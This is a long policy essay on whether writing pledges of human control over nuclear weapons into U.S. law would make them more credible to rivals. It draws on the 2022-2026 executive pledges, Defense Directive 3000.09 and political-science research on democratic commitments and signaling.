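# Writing AI Restraint into Domestic Law: Whether Statutes Make Pledges of Human Control over Nuclear Weapons Credible to Rivals

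## Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons, and the forms a law can take

Human control over nuclear weapons is the principle that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), decide whether to use them. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have all affirmed some version of it. India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The wording differs by country, and the nuclear states have not agreed on which uses of AI the principle rules out.

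The United States first promised human control over nuclear weapons through an executive pledge, a promise of restraint that a president or a department makes and that a successor can drop without a vote. Members of Congress have since tried to turn it into a statutory restraint, a limit on the government's own conduct written into law. The pledge exists partly to reassure rivals, chiefly China and Russia, so the test of such a law is whether it would give them more reason to believe the promise than a president's word does.

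### How the United States decides on a launch, and where AI could enter

Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor any other official has to approve the order. Drozdenko (2022), in *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat*, urged President Biden to end this arrangement. But much of the deciding happens years earlier, when the president approves general guidance on using nuclear weapons and the secretary of defense approves the plans based on it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises on those plans and lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) describes. In a crisis, the president chooses among options that planners have already prepared.

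The hardest case is an incoming missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of the launches, radars track the missiles, and officers judge whether the attack is real. Senior commanders then brief the president over a secure line. A president who decides to strike picks an option and proves his or her identity with a code. A command center turns the order into a short coded message, and missile, submarine and bomber crews check it against their own codes before they launch. The people, sensors, communications and procedures that carry this out are called nuclear command and control.

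An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves the president only minutes to decide how to respond. The U.S. Department of Defense plays down that pressure. It keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not rely on it, because American forces can absorb a first strike and still retaliate. It expects that the president would have time for full deliberation in the scenarios it considers most plausible.

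AI could enter this sequence at five points:

- **Warning.** Software could sort satellite and radar data faster than people can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* counts this as potentially stabilizing, since it could give leaders more time.
- **Advice.** A model could summarize the situation for the president or rank the options. The danger here is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much and going along with its recommendation without independent judgment.
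- **Targeting.** AI could help find and track an enemy's missiles and submarines. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a state which fears for its retaliatory force may respond by building more weapons.
- **Transmission.** Software could route or protect the order on its way to the crews. An interview in War on the Rocks mentions work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control, although the Pentagon's main effort lies in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.
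- **Launch.** A machine could release the weapon with no person needed.

Officials do not treat the last of these as close. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in November 2024 that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The earlier points are harder to police. Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan wrote in 2025 that AI in command and control would destabilize relations among nuclear states by reducing direct human involvement. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) includes his warning but still favors some use of AI.

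Much of the debate uses the phrase "in the loop". The Defense Department adopted a definition in 2012 under which a human is in the loop if a weapon cannot engage a target until a person has selected and authorized it. If a human is "on the loop", the weapon can act without that person's consent, but the person can stop it. The definition suits a drone or an air-defense gun better than it suits a president, because a president who reads a screen and gives the order is in the loop even if a model produced everything on the screen.

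### What makes a promise believable

A promise is credible when the listener has reason to expect the speaker to keep it even after keeping it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by June. The promise alone is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make or break. If the builder signs a contract that takes $200 off the bill for every late day, that is tying hands, because breaking the promise would now cost the builder money. If the builder instead buys the cabinets in March with no right of return, that is a sunk cost, because the money is spent whether or not the kitchen gets finished. The purchase shows that the builder was serious in March, since someone who meant to walk away would have kept the money. The penalty still gives the builder a reason to finish on time when a better-paid job comes along in May.

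Governments that promise restraint face a harder version of the same problem, because a rival loses far more from misplaced trust than a customer does. How much would the United States lose by dropping each of its pledges?

### The executive pledges, 2022 to 2024

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated July 29, 2022, for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members. They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. On a plain reading, "informing" extends the pledge to the warning and advice that come before a decision, as well as the launch that comes after. But the pledge covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions are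 critical.

A working paper is not legally binding and has no procedure for withdrawal. An American president who disowned it would embarrass two allies in front of the treaty's other members, and France would have grounds to complain because it cited the commitment again in its national report for the 2026 conference. The diplomatic damage would probably be modest.

In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, its main public statement of nuclear policy, the U.S. Department of Defense wrote that the country will "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. This is the firmest of the four pledges because it is national policy and names the president. It is also easy to drop. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review* explains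 that the last four presidents had each produced a review in their first years in office, and that each could use it to change declared policy. A new administration can also let the pledge lapse without repudiating it, simply by not repeating it. In 2026 the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in place of a new posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

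In May 2026 the Trump administration told the treaty's members that it would retain a human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the pledge, and in substance it is one, although it omits the words "all actions critical to". The pledge has so far survived a change of party, which may give a rival some comfort, but the new administration kept it by choice.

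The third pledge was dropped between the first and final versions of a U.S. declaration on military AI. The State Department unveiled the declaration at a summit in The Hague on February 16, 2023, and invited other countries to endorse it. One clause repeated the 2022 formula almost word for word, with "should" in place of "will", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. That version contained twelve sets of best practices, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). The final text of November 2023, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures, and none of them mentions nuclear weapons. Later that month, 47 states had endorsed this final text, according to Vergun (2023),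 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*.

Removing the clause took only an edit to the declaration, which created no duty even with the clause in place. Steene and Jenks (2023) stress in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration adds nothing to a state's legal obligations, and Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop it. The declaration is close to a textbook description of cheap talk. Any state, including the United States, could endorse its principles and then violate them "with impunity", the arms-control analyst Michael Klare concluded in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate*.

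China did not join these pledges at first. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" with a nuclear clause much like the earlier ones. The United States endorsed it but China did not sign, Fortune (2024) reported. On November 16, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It is the narrowest of the four pledges because it covers only the decision. It leaves out carrying out the order, as well as the warning and advice that "informing" had covered.

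No signed document backs the pledge. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* called it a win to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting, but "wouldn't call it an agreement". When a reporter asked Sullivan that day whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the pledge, he answered "No, obviously not", according to the White House transcript. If Washington dropped the pledge, its main loss would be China's half of it, which Beijing could then treat as void.

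### Defense Department Directive 3000.09

In addition to these public promises, the Pentagon has an internal rule, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". It dates from 2012 and was reissued in January 2023 with its core unchanged (Garamone 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapons must pass testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded, though Steene and Jenks note that the directive exempts some systems.

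The directive has large gaps where nuclear weapons are concerned. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it bans no particular weapon. It also does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The directive governs weapon systems, but much of the worry about nuclear AI concerns software that does not fire weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should start treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

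The directive is as easy to change as the pledges. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. A rival reassured by the old text would have to check each new version.

### From a sense of Congress to a criminal penalty

A statute is harder to undo. Repeal takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The political scientists Lisa Martin and Charles Lipson see such hurdles as a reason to trust democracies' commitments. But laws can take very different forms, which the table lists from weakest to strongest, with invented wording for each.

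| Form | What it might look like | If the executive branch ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of Congress | "It is the sense of Congress that a human should decide on any nuclear launch." | Nothing follows in law. Congress has given an opinion. |
| Statement of policy | "It is the policy of the United States that AI should not decide on a nuclear launch." | No act becomes illegal, though critics can point to the text. |
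| Reporting duty | "The Secretary of Defense shall report each year on all uses of AI in nuclear command and control." | Withholding the report breaks the law. The use of AI stays lawful. |
| Funding bar | "No funds may support a system that allows AI to launch a nuclear weapon." | Spending federal money on the system breaks the law. |
| Outright prohibition | "No officer or employee may use AI to launch a nuclear weapon." | The act itself is illegal, whatever money pays for it. |
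| Prohibition with penalties | The same, plus "Whoever knowingly violates this section shall face up to ten years in prison." | Individuals risk punishment, if a prosecutor brings a case. |

Congress used the second form, a statement of policy, to address AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of its defense act for fiscal year 2025. Reporting duties are also common in nuclear law. *Chapter 24* of the U.S. Code, for example, requires the secretary of defense to brief the defense committees by March 15 each year on the strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons. Such a duty doesn't directly restrain anyone, but it can alert Congress to a change in time to object.

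This ranking reflects legal force on paper, and the order can change in practice. Much depends on whether the law includes a waiver, which is a power to set the limit aside in a given case. A prohibition that the president can waive at will may restrain less than a reporting duty with no exceptions. A funding bar also arguably belongs above a bare prohibition. The Constitution allows no money out of the Treasury without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act already threatens officials with punishment if they knowingly spend money without authority. A funding bar would also take effect earlier. The Pentagon would need years of contracts to build an automated launch system, and the bar would apply to every one of them, while a ban on the launch itself would apply only in the last minutes of a crisis, when no court could act.

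Congress passes most clauses of this kind as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the act, which authorizes programs, recommends funding for them and gives the Pentagon instructions. The 2022 act, for example, ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command systems. Money for programs comes from a separate appropriations act, which other committees write, so Congress can authorize a program without funding it.

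Congress can put a funding bar in an appropriations act or in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In an appropriations act, the bar normally expires with the fiscal year, so its supporters must get it passed again every year. In an NDAA, it may cover only that year's money, or it may amend the US Code and remain in force until Congress repeals it. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach proposals that are too small or too contentious to pass alone. A later NDAA can amend or remove the bar in the same way, since few members will vote down the whole bill over one provision.

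## Why legislatures may make a democracy's promises more credible

Should a foreign government trust a pledge more because the statute behind it is hard to repeal? Modern research rates democracies as better partners than older writers did, though it is far from unanimous. Thucydides was skeptical of the "inconstant commons", and Tocqueville complained in 1835 that a democracy will abandon a long-matured plan to satisfy a passing passion. Kiesow Cortez cites both in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements* before turning to the modern research.

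The modern version of the complaint blames legislatures. Congress has denied presidents fast-track trade authority, which lets them put a trade deal to a yes-or-no vote without amendments, and has refused some foreign aid packages. Western European parliaments have hindered economic integration. On this view, dictators can bluff with confidence because they consult nobody, and a democracy would do better to speak with one voice abroad and keep its legislature out of foreign policy.

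### Martin's case for letting legislatures in

Martin (2000) argued in *Democratic commitments* that legislatures, and especially the openness of their proceedings, make a government's commitments to other countries more credible.

Some trade deals require changes in American law. If Congress first sees the terms after the president has signed, it may refuse to pass them, and a partner that has already fought its own farmers over the deal gets nothing in return. Foreign negotiators know this, so they discount the president's promises from the start. If the relevant committees take part early, the president learns which terms Congress will accept and stops offering the others. This limits the president's freedom but makes the president's promises more credible, and partners may concede more in return for them.

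The legislative process also matters because it is public. Foreign embassies can read hearings, count votes, and tell whether legislators are arguing over an agreement's details or over whether to have one at all. They don't have to rely on the president's account of how much support the deal has at home, which any president has a reason to exaggerate.

Leaving is also harder once a legislature has helped to make the commitment, because much of it will be in statutes and budgets that the executive can't change alone. Political scientists use the term veto player for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, whose work Kiesow Cortez summarizes, give a well-known example. A state strong enough to protect private property is also strong enough to seize it. After England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, a stronger Parliament and more independent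 judges reduced that danger, and North and Weingast treat the change as a crucial factor in the economic upsurge that followed. But veto players protect whatever policy already exists, so until Congress passes a restraint, they protect the executive's freedom to act.

Martin's argument consists of testable claims. Legislatures influence international cooperation even where the executive appears to run it. Their regular participation makes a state's commitments more credible, and states with more credible commitments cooperate more. She adds an important condition: the participation must be institutionalized, following settled procedures that foreigners can learn and anticipate. Under such procedures, even rancorous exchanges between the branches help, unlike a surprise move on the House floor. For nuclear weapons, the annual briefing that the secretary of defense owes the defense committees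 fits this condition better than a single amendment that nobody follows up.

She examined the argument in four areas.

- **Economic sanctions.** Sanctions hurt exporters in the country that imposes them, so allies who are asked to join may suspect that the president will give up early. On Martin's reasoning, sanctions with Congress behind them should worry allies less, because the exporters would then have to win over Congress as well as the White House.
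- **Treaties and executive agreements.** A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and an executive agreement doesn't. One common explanation, which Martin labeled the evasion hypothesis, is that presidents use executive agreements to get around a hostile Senate. If it were right, the form of an agreement would reflect the count of friendly senators and tell a foreign government nothing about American intentions.
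- **Food aid.** Under an act of 1954, the United States sold surplus crops to poorer countries through a long series of separate deals. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes four such agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, each with a different list of goods or quantities. Congress left the bargaining to the executive but set the terms of the authority, and Martin studied how that delegation worked and how the aid became linked to other goals.
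- **European integration.** Ministers agree on common rules in Brussels, and each member state must then carry them out at home. Parliaments differ in how early they get involved. Denmark's, for example, gives ministers a mandate before they negotiate. Martin looked at why member states chose different arrangements and at how national parliaments influenced the implementation of the EU's internal market.

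Martin concluded that working with a legislature through established procedures strengthened both a government's bargaining position and its commitments. The four areas studied differ enough that one unusual case is unlikely to explain the result. But the result is weaker evidence about weapons, because none of the areas centers on limiting a state's own armed forces.

### Treaties as signals

In *The President and International Commitments*, Martin (2003) returns to the choice between treaties and executive agreements, asking why a president would ever go to the Senate when an easier route exists. She argues that because a treaty takes time and political effort, choosing one signals to other governments that the president intends to comply.

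For example, suppose a treaty takes a president 4 units of political effort. A president who means to keep the agreement for years expects to gain 10 from it, while one who plans to walk away soon expects to gain only 3. Only the first will make the effort, so a partner who sees a treaty can infer that the president is sincere. The signal works as long as the effort required is more than an insincere president would gain and less than a sincere one would. If the stakes double but the effort stays at 4, the gains become 20 and 6. The insincere president will then make the effort too, and the partner can no longer infer sincerity from a treaty.

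This may help explain why Martin expected the agreements with the highest benefits to be treaties, but did not expect more reliable governments to use treaties more often overall. She tested the model on 4,953 American agreements from 1980 to 1999, estimating each one's value from the partner's total and per-person national income and whether the agreement had more than two parties. Nyarko (2019) reports in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* that the value of the relationship predicted the choice of a treaty, but the president's support in the Senate did not. That counts against the evasion hypothesis. Martin also noted that allies sometimes ask Washington to turn a long-standing executive agreement into a treaty, and give American long-term commitment as the reason.

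Other scholars read similar records differently. Lawrence Margolis studied the agreements of 1943 to 1977 and concluded that the choice of form did follow the distribution of seats in Congress. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway examined 3,119 agreements from 1980 to 2000 and attributed the pattern to history. After the Second World War, Congress gave presidents wide authority over trade because it wanted to lower trade barriers, but guarded its role in human rights because it feared for American sovereignty. These practices became habits that continued after the original reasons for them had gone. If Hathaway is right, a foreign government that treats the form of an agreement as a sign of sincerity is reading too much into a convention. Nyarko points out that all three studies infer a president's motive from the choice of form, even though many different motives could produce the same choice.

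The signaling argument applies only partly to statutes, because it depends on somebody giving something up. Nyarko observes that when Congress has authorized a type of agreement in advance, as it usually has, the president needs no further votes and so spends no political capital getting them. A restraint passed inside a defense bill has a similar weakness, because the president was going to sign the bill anyway, so the signature is little evidence of what the president thinks of that clause.

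### Lipson on why democratic bargains hold

Lipson reached a conclusion close to Martin's by asking why democracies almost never fight each other. *Reliable Partners* (Lipson 2005, first published in 2003) attributes this to a "contracting advantage". Constitutional democracies can settle their disputes through lasting agreements because each expects the other to stick to the bargain, so they rarely need to fight.

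Lipson attributed the advantage to several features of democratic government, the first of which is openness to scrutiny. Outsiders can follow a democracy's debates, which makes it hard for the government to bluff, deceive or launch a surprise attack. Lipson accepted that this openness weakens a democracy in bargaining, since the other side can learn its negotiating position, but he thought it also makes the democracy's promises easier to believe.

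Predictable succession may also make a democracy's promises more credible. In a chapter on changes of leadership as a cause of war, Lipson argued that democracies have a structural advantage. A new president takes office on a known date by a known procedure and inherits the laws already in force. In a dictatorship, the successor may come to power through a coup or a palace struggle, and foreigners can't easily predict which of the old ruler's promises the successor will keep.

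Elections give leaders a reason to keep their word if voters punish those who abandon public commitments. Constitutions constrain leaders even when voters are not paying attention, by binding leaders to rules and leaving some decisions to officials who do not answer to them. Lipson argued that when democracies consider breaking an agreement, they debate it openly, which gives the partner advance notice and a chance to protect itself.

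The plainest difference between a statute and a pledge is that rivals get advance notice of a statute's repeal. Repealing a funding bar requires drafting a bill, getting it through Congress and putting the result in the public record, so a foreign ministry with a few competent analysts would see it coming. If an administration just stops repeating an executive pledge, a rival may need years to work out whether the policy has changed.

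Governments make many informal commitments despite the advantages of formal ones. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, Lipson (1991) found that informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation. Some concern matters of the highest importance, such as the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Lipson argued that governments choose informality to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid the political obstacles of ratification, to move quickly and quietly, and to keep the freedom to change or renounce the deal later.

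The Lima statement fits this description. By Lipson's reasoning, the lack of a signed text was useful because it allowed two wary governments to agree at all. Demanding a formal pledge may therefore lead one side to refuse to make it.

A nuclear case in Lipson's notes shows the drawback of this flexibility. The Carter administration had signed SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but the Senate never approved it. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets did the same. To an international lawyer, that was standard language of obligation. The Reagan administration argued over the position for more than a year before the president publicly endorsed it, and even then he left it unclear which parts of the treaty the country would observe. Lipson noted that neither Congress nor the courts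 had to treat such statements by the executive branch as binding. In June 1985 Reagan repeated the commitment but accused Moscow of irreversible violations and reserved the right to respond in proportion. The following year he abandoned the treaty's limits, which required no vote.

Nyarko relays an account by the legal scholars Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison in which the executive branch first intended SALT II as an executive agreement, but the Senate pressed for a treaty. So the choice of a treaty, the more demanding form, reflected the Senate's wishes at least as much as the president's. The Senate's demand left the two superpowers with an unratified treaty and an informal promise to respect it.

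### Do formal commitments last longer?

Martin's signaling argument implies that treaties should outlast executive agreements, because only committed presidents would make the effort to get a treaty ratified. Hathaway argued the reverse. Most executive agreements rest on legislation that both chambers passed, and she thought a president would usually find it harder to withdraw unilaterally from one of those than from a treaty. Many treaties also have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a separate law, which it may never do, even after ratification.

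Nyarko tested the two views with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to compare how long groups of patients live. He recorded the year each of 7,966 American treaties and executive agreements from 1982 to 2012 dropped off the State Department's official list of agreements in force. He then compared the share of each type still in force after a given number of years. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements. The gap remained when he accounted for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and whether different parties controlled the branches of government.

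Barbara Koremenos objected that many of these agreements were never supposed to last. When a three-year deal to sell cotton ends on schedule, nobody has broken a promise, yet Nyarko's method counts it as a failure. Her own random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty series has 76 that include the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with matters where the future was hard to predict and to have a fixed term. On her account, presidents use executive agreements for short-lived arrangements, which could explain at least part of the gap that Nyarko found.

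She also argued that a time limit can make a commitment more believable. Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room for the growth they expected. A permanent deal would probably have failed, but a temporary one gave every government a reason to comply until the next negotiation. The members did redistribute the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and their cooperation lasted far longer than any single agreement.

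Koremenos also warned that a commitment may be permanent because it requires little. The United States has ratified human rights treaties of unlimited duration that are so vague they barely require it to change its behavior. The coffee agreements arguably required more, though they expired.

For statutes on nuclear AI, this makes the choice between a permanent clause and a yearly one less obvious. A permanent statement of policy could stay in the US Code for decades without stopping anything, while a funding bar that Congress renews each year could stop a great deal, and each renewal would show a rival that Congress still supports it. The military uses of AI are also very hard to predict, which by her reasoning favors a fixed term. But the renewals would have to be dependable, because a bar that lapsed for one year in a budget fight might frighten a rival more than if it had never existed.

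A treaty's direct effect in American law ends when the president withdraws from the agreement, but Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) explains that the legislation behind an agreement keeps its legal force. The dispute between Hathaway and Nyarko does not affect this difference, which matters more for a statutory restraint than how long treaties last on average. A purely domestic restraint would be sturdier still in this respect, because there would be no international agreement for the president to leave. Nyarko cites Koremenos's finding that 70 percent of the international agreements in her sample let a party withdraw and 19 percent have escape clauses to show how many legal exits exist whatever form an agreement takes. A statute gives the president such an exit only if Congress writes one in.

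### Do democracies keep their promises better?

Some of the best evidence for Lipson's point about succession comes from Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), who studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. They identified cases in which a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the old one had, since policy is most likely to change then. In nondemocracies, such changes were associated with ending alliances before their scheduled date, but in democracies they had no effect on the chance of an early end. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, examined leadership changes from 1918 to 2018 and found that democracies were also more consistent in foreign policy generally. They attribute this to how democracies select leaders and make policy, which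 gives new leaders less incentive and less opportunity to change course.

That fits the survival of the American pledge under Trump, but it doesn't show that legislatures were responsible. Elections, courts, a professional civil service or agreement between the parties could produce the same steadiness.

*Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements* (Lupu 2015) comes closer to isolating the legislature's effect. Lupu asked whether joining a human rights treaty restrains a government more when its legislature has real power to block it. Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that already behave well may be the most likely to sign. After adjusting for this, he found that treaties restrained governments more where legislative veto players were stronger. A government that wants to repress by legal means needs the legislature's consent, and one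 that bypasses the legislature runs greater risks.

Lupu's study is the closest of these to the problem of nuclear restraint, since a human rights treaty mostly limits what a government does at home and the other members get little in return. But the comparison is imperfect, because victims of repression know what has happened to them and can tell legislators, whereas a change in a warning system's software has no such witnesses.

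Some evidence from wartime alliances points the other way. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) accepted that democracies' alliances last longer but denied that this makes democracies more reliable allies. An alliance can last for decades without anyone having to fight for it. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to join their allies' wars.

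In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) traced much of the disagreement to which wars each side counted. Gartzke and Gleditsch's main analysis covered every war that involved a member of a defense pact and recorded whether the other members joined, regardless of whether the treaty required them to. Brett Ashley Leeds's 2003 study counted only wars in which the alliance's obligations applied, and found that democracies broke their word less often. Under the SEATO pact in Southeast Asia, for example, the United States limited its duty to fight to cases of "communist aggression", so it had no obligation to defend Pakistan in a war with India. Gartzke and Gleditsch's method would count American absence from such a war as a failure, while Leeds's would exclude the war.

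Gartzke and Gleditsch also reported a link between democracy and broken alliances, using a partial update of Leeds's data. Chiba and colleagues, a team that includes Leeds, replied that the link disappears when Leeds's method is applied to that update. Their reply is persuasive on the narrow question of who breaks treaties, but they also concede that a country can keep its record clean by promising less.

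In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, however, Nieman and Gibler (2023) attribute an ally's reliability to its geopolitical situation and its opportunities to renege, rather than to its domestic institutions. The record outside security is also mixed. Kiesow Cortez cites evidence that democracies make stronger environmental commitments, but notes that proof of better environmental results is much harder to find. Kiesow Cortez also cites Beth Simmons's finding that democracies were less likely to comply with an article of the International Monetary Fund's rules, and concludes that there is no clear-cut evidence that democracies as such are better at meeting their international obligations.

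This evidence gives a rival no reason to trust an American promise just because a democracy made it. The narrower finding that democracies' commitments survive changes of leadership has held up better, and it matters most for a pledge that any new president could drop.

### Careful promises

Chiba and colleagues set out to explain why many alliances contain surprisingly weak promises. If the point of an alliance is to deter attackers, why would states agree only to consult each other in a crisis? They argue that leaders who expect severe consequences for breaking a promise are careful about what they promise. Democratic leaders expect worse consequences on average, so they should write more cautious treaties.

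They examined 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003. In 171 of them, or 32 percent, the members promised to consult one another but did not promise to fight or to stay neutral. They estimated how the chance of such a weak pact changes with the share of democracies among the founding members, holding constant the number of members, the similarity of their interests, the threats they faced and whether any of them was at war. The estimated chance was 0.20 with no democracies, 0.35 when half the members were democracies and 0.55 when all of them were.

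In 116 of the 260 defense pacts in the data, members showed another kind of caution by agreeing to fight only under stated conditions, such as an attack by a particular enemy or in a particular region. Pacts among democracies were more likely to contain such limits than pacts among nondemocracies, though the estimates are less certain because few defense pacts had only democratic members.

Legislators may add to the caution. A president with two years left in office might not worry about a promise that comes due in twenty. But Chiba and colleagues point out that treaties also need the support of politicians who hope to hold power one day and may press for wording that leaves them freedom to act.

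If these findings carry over to a law on nuclear AI, Congress would be cautious in one of two ways. It might choose a weak obligation, such as a duty to report or a statement of what policy "should" be, much as allies promise only to consult each other. Or it might write a firm but narrow prohibition, for example by forbidding AI to launch a weapon while still allowing its use for warning and advice, or by adding a waiver for emergencies. A broad, firm and unconditional ban would be unusual. This prediction is extrapolated from alliances and assumes that legislators believe the law will bind. If they think nobody would enforce it, they could write it in sweeping terms.

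Chiba and colleagues distinguish between constraint, where a commitment makes a state do what it would rather not, and screening, where the commitment only shows which states already meant to behave that way. They argue that the two go together because states that expect their promises to constrain them choose those promises more carefully. When such a state accepts a demanding commitment, a rival can therefore conclude that it is confident of keeping it.

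A ban on letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon by itself would mostly identify governments that already intended to comply, rather than change their behavior. American officials say they have no wish to build such a system, so they would give up little by accepting the ban, and Beijing would learn little from it. A limit on AI that ranks the president's options or sorts warning data would restrict tools that parts of the Pentagon may want. It would be harder to pass, so Beijing would learn more if it did pass.

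### From partners to rivals

Martin and Lipson wrote mainly about agreements, in which each side gives something up. A government that breaks an agreement risks losing what it was getting in return, such as market access, an ally's help or lower tariffs. A restraint that Congress imposes on the United States alone includes no such exchange. China would owe nothing under it, so it could not punish a breach by withholding something in return. The Lima statement is the closest thing to an exchange.

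Agreements also give some people at home a reason to want them to continue. American farmers sold surplus crops under the food-aid program and had good reason to complain if it stopped. But few voters would notice the repeal of a limit on AI in nuclear command and control. Arms control groups would protest, but nobody's income would depend on the limit, and some contractors might earn more without it.

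John Yoo, a scholar in the treaty debate whose theory Nyarko summarizes, did consider a rival. He imagined the United States and China negotiating over a territory they might otherwise fight for. The struggle to get a treaty approved would reveal what American leaders really thought of their chances in a war, and that knowledge could help the two sides agree on terms. But China would learn how strong the United States believes itself to be, not whether it would keep its word afterward. Governments also work hard to hide weaknesses in their nuclear forces, so a debate on nuclear command is likely to be less candid than Yoo's example requires.

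Lipson thought the contracting advantage was strongest when both sides were democracies, and neither China nor Russia is one. This matters less for a one-sided restraint, because only the United States has to keep the promise, and its institutions work the same way whoever the rival is. But the promise still has to convince rivals, and leaders who have never had a legislature overrule them may doubt that Congress could stop a president in a nuclear crisis. They may also suspect that the public debate is a performance.

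Lipson's point about advance notice carries over from partners to rivals better than the rest of the theory because it doesn't require shared values, an exchange of benefits or faith in American voters. A Chinese official who distrusts Washington can still read a bill that would repeal a restraint and warn Beijing months before it takes effect. The warning is useful only if the executive branch obeys the law until Congress repeals it.

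## When a law adds to a pledge and when it adds nothing

A law that forbids AI from launching nuclear weapons could make China more confident in the American pledge in the two ways that Chiba and colleagues distinguished. Passing the law may show that the government already prefers restraint (screening, or selection), and the law may keep a government that would rather break the pledge from doing so (constraint).

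If a law works only through selection, Beijing learns all it will learn from the law on the day it passes, and enforcement hardly matters. The passage of a law that works through constraint means little to Beijing, because the law's effect depends on what happens years later, when a president wants to do what it forbids.

### Fearon on tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares tying hands with sinking costs as ways for a leader to be believed. In its model, a leader wants to protect an ally that a rival may attack, but the rival doesn't know whether the leader would fight. The leader can send a signal before the rival decides whether to attack.

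Mobilizing troops is a sunk cost, so it gives the leader no new reason to fight. The mobilization persuades the rival only if it costs more than a leader who meant to back down would spend on a bluff, even one that was sure to work.

A public promise makes it harder for a leader to back down, because voters will punish a leader who does. Fearon called this punishment audience costs. The leader loses nothing by promising if the rival stays away. The promise persuades the rival because a leader who has made it would now rather fight than face the voters, and a leader who dreads having to choose between the two won't make it.

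Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either signal. If bluffing were worthwhile, so many leaders would do it that rivals would stop believing the signal. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands than by mobilizing, because they face no penalty when a promise works but must pay for mobilization even when it works. However, tying their hands raises the risk of war, because a leader who can't back down will fight if the rival attacks anyway.

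Real leaders sometimes bluff, which Fearon left as a puzzle. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilization costs money but also makes victory more likely, which gives the leader a new reason to fight. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again.

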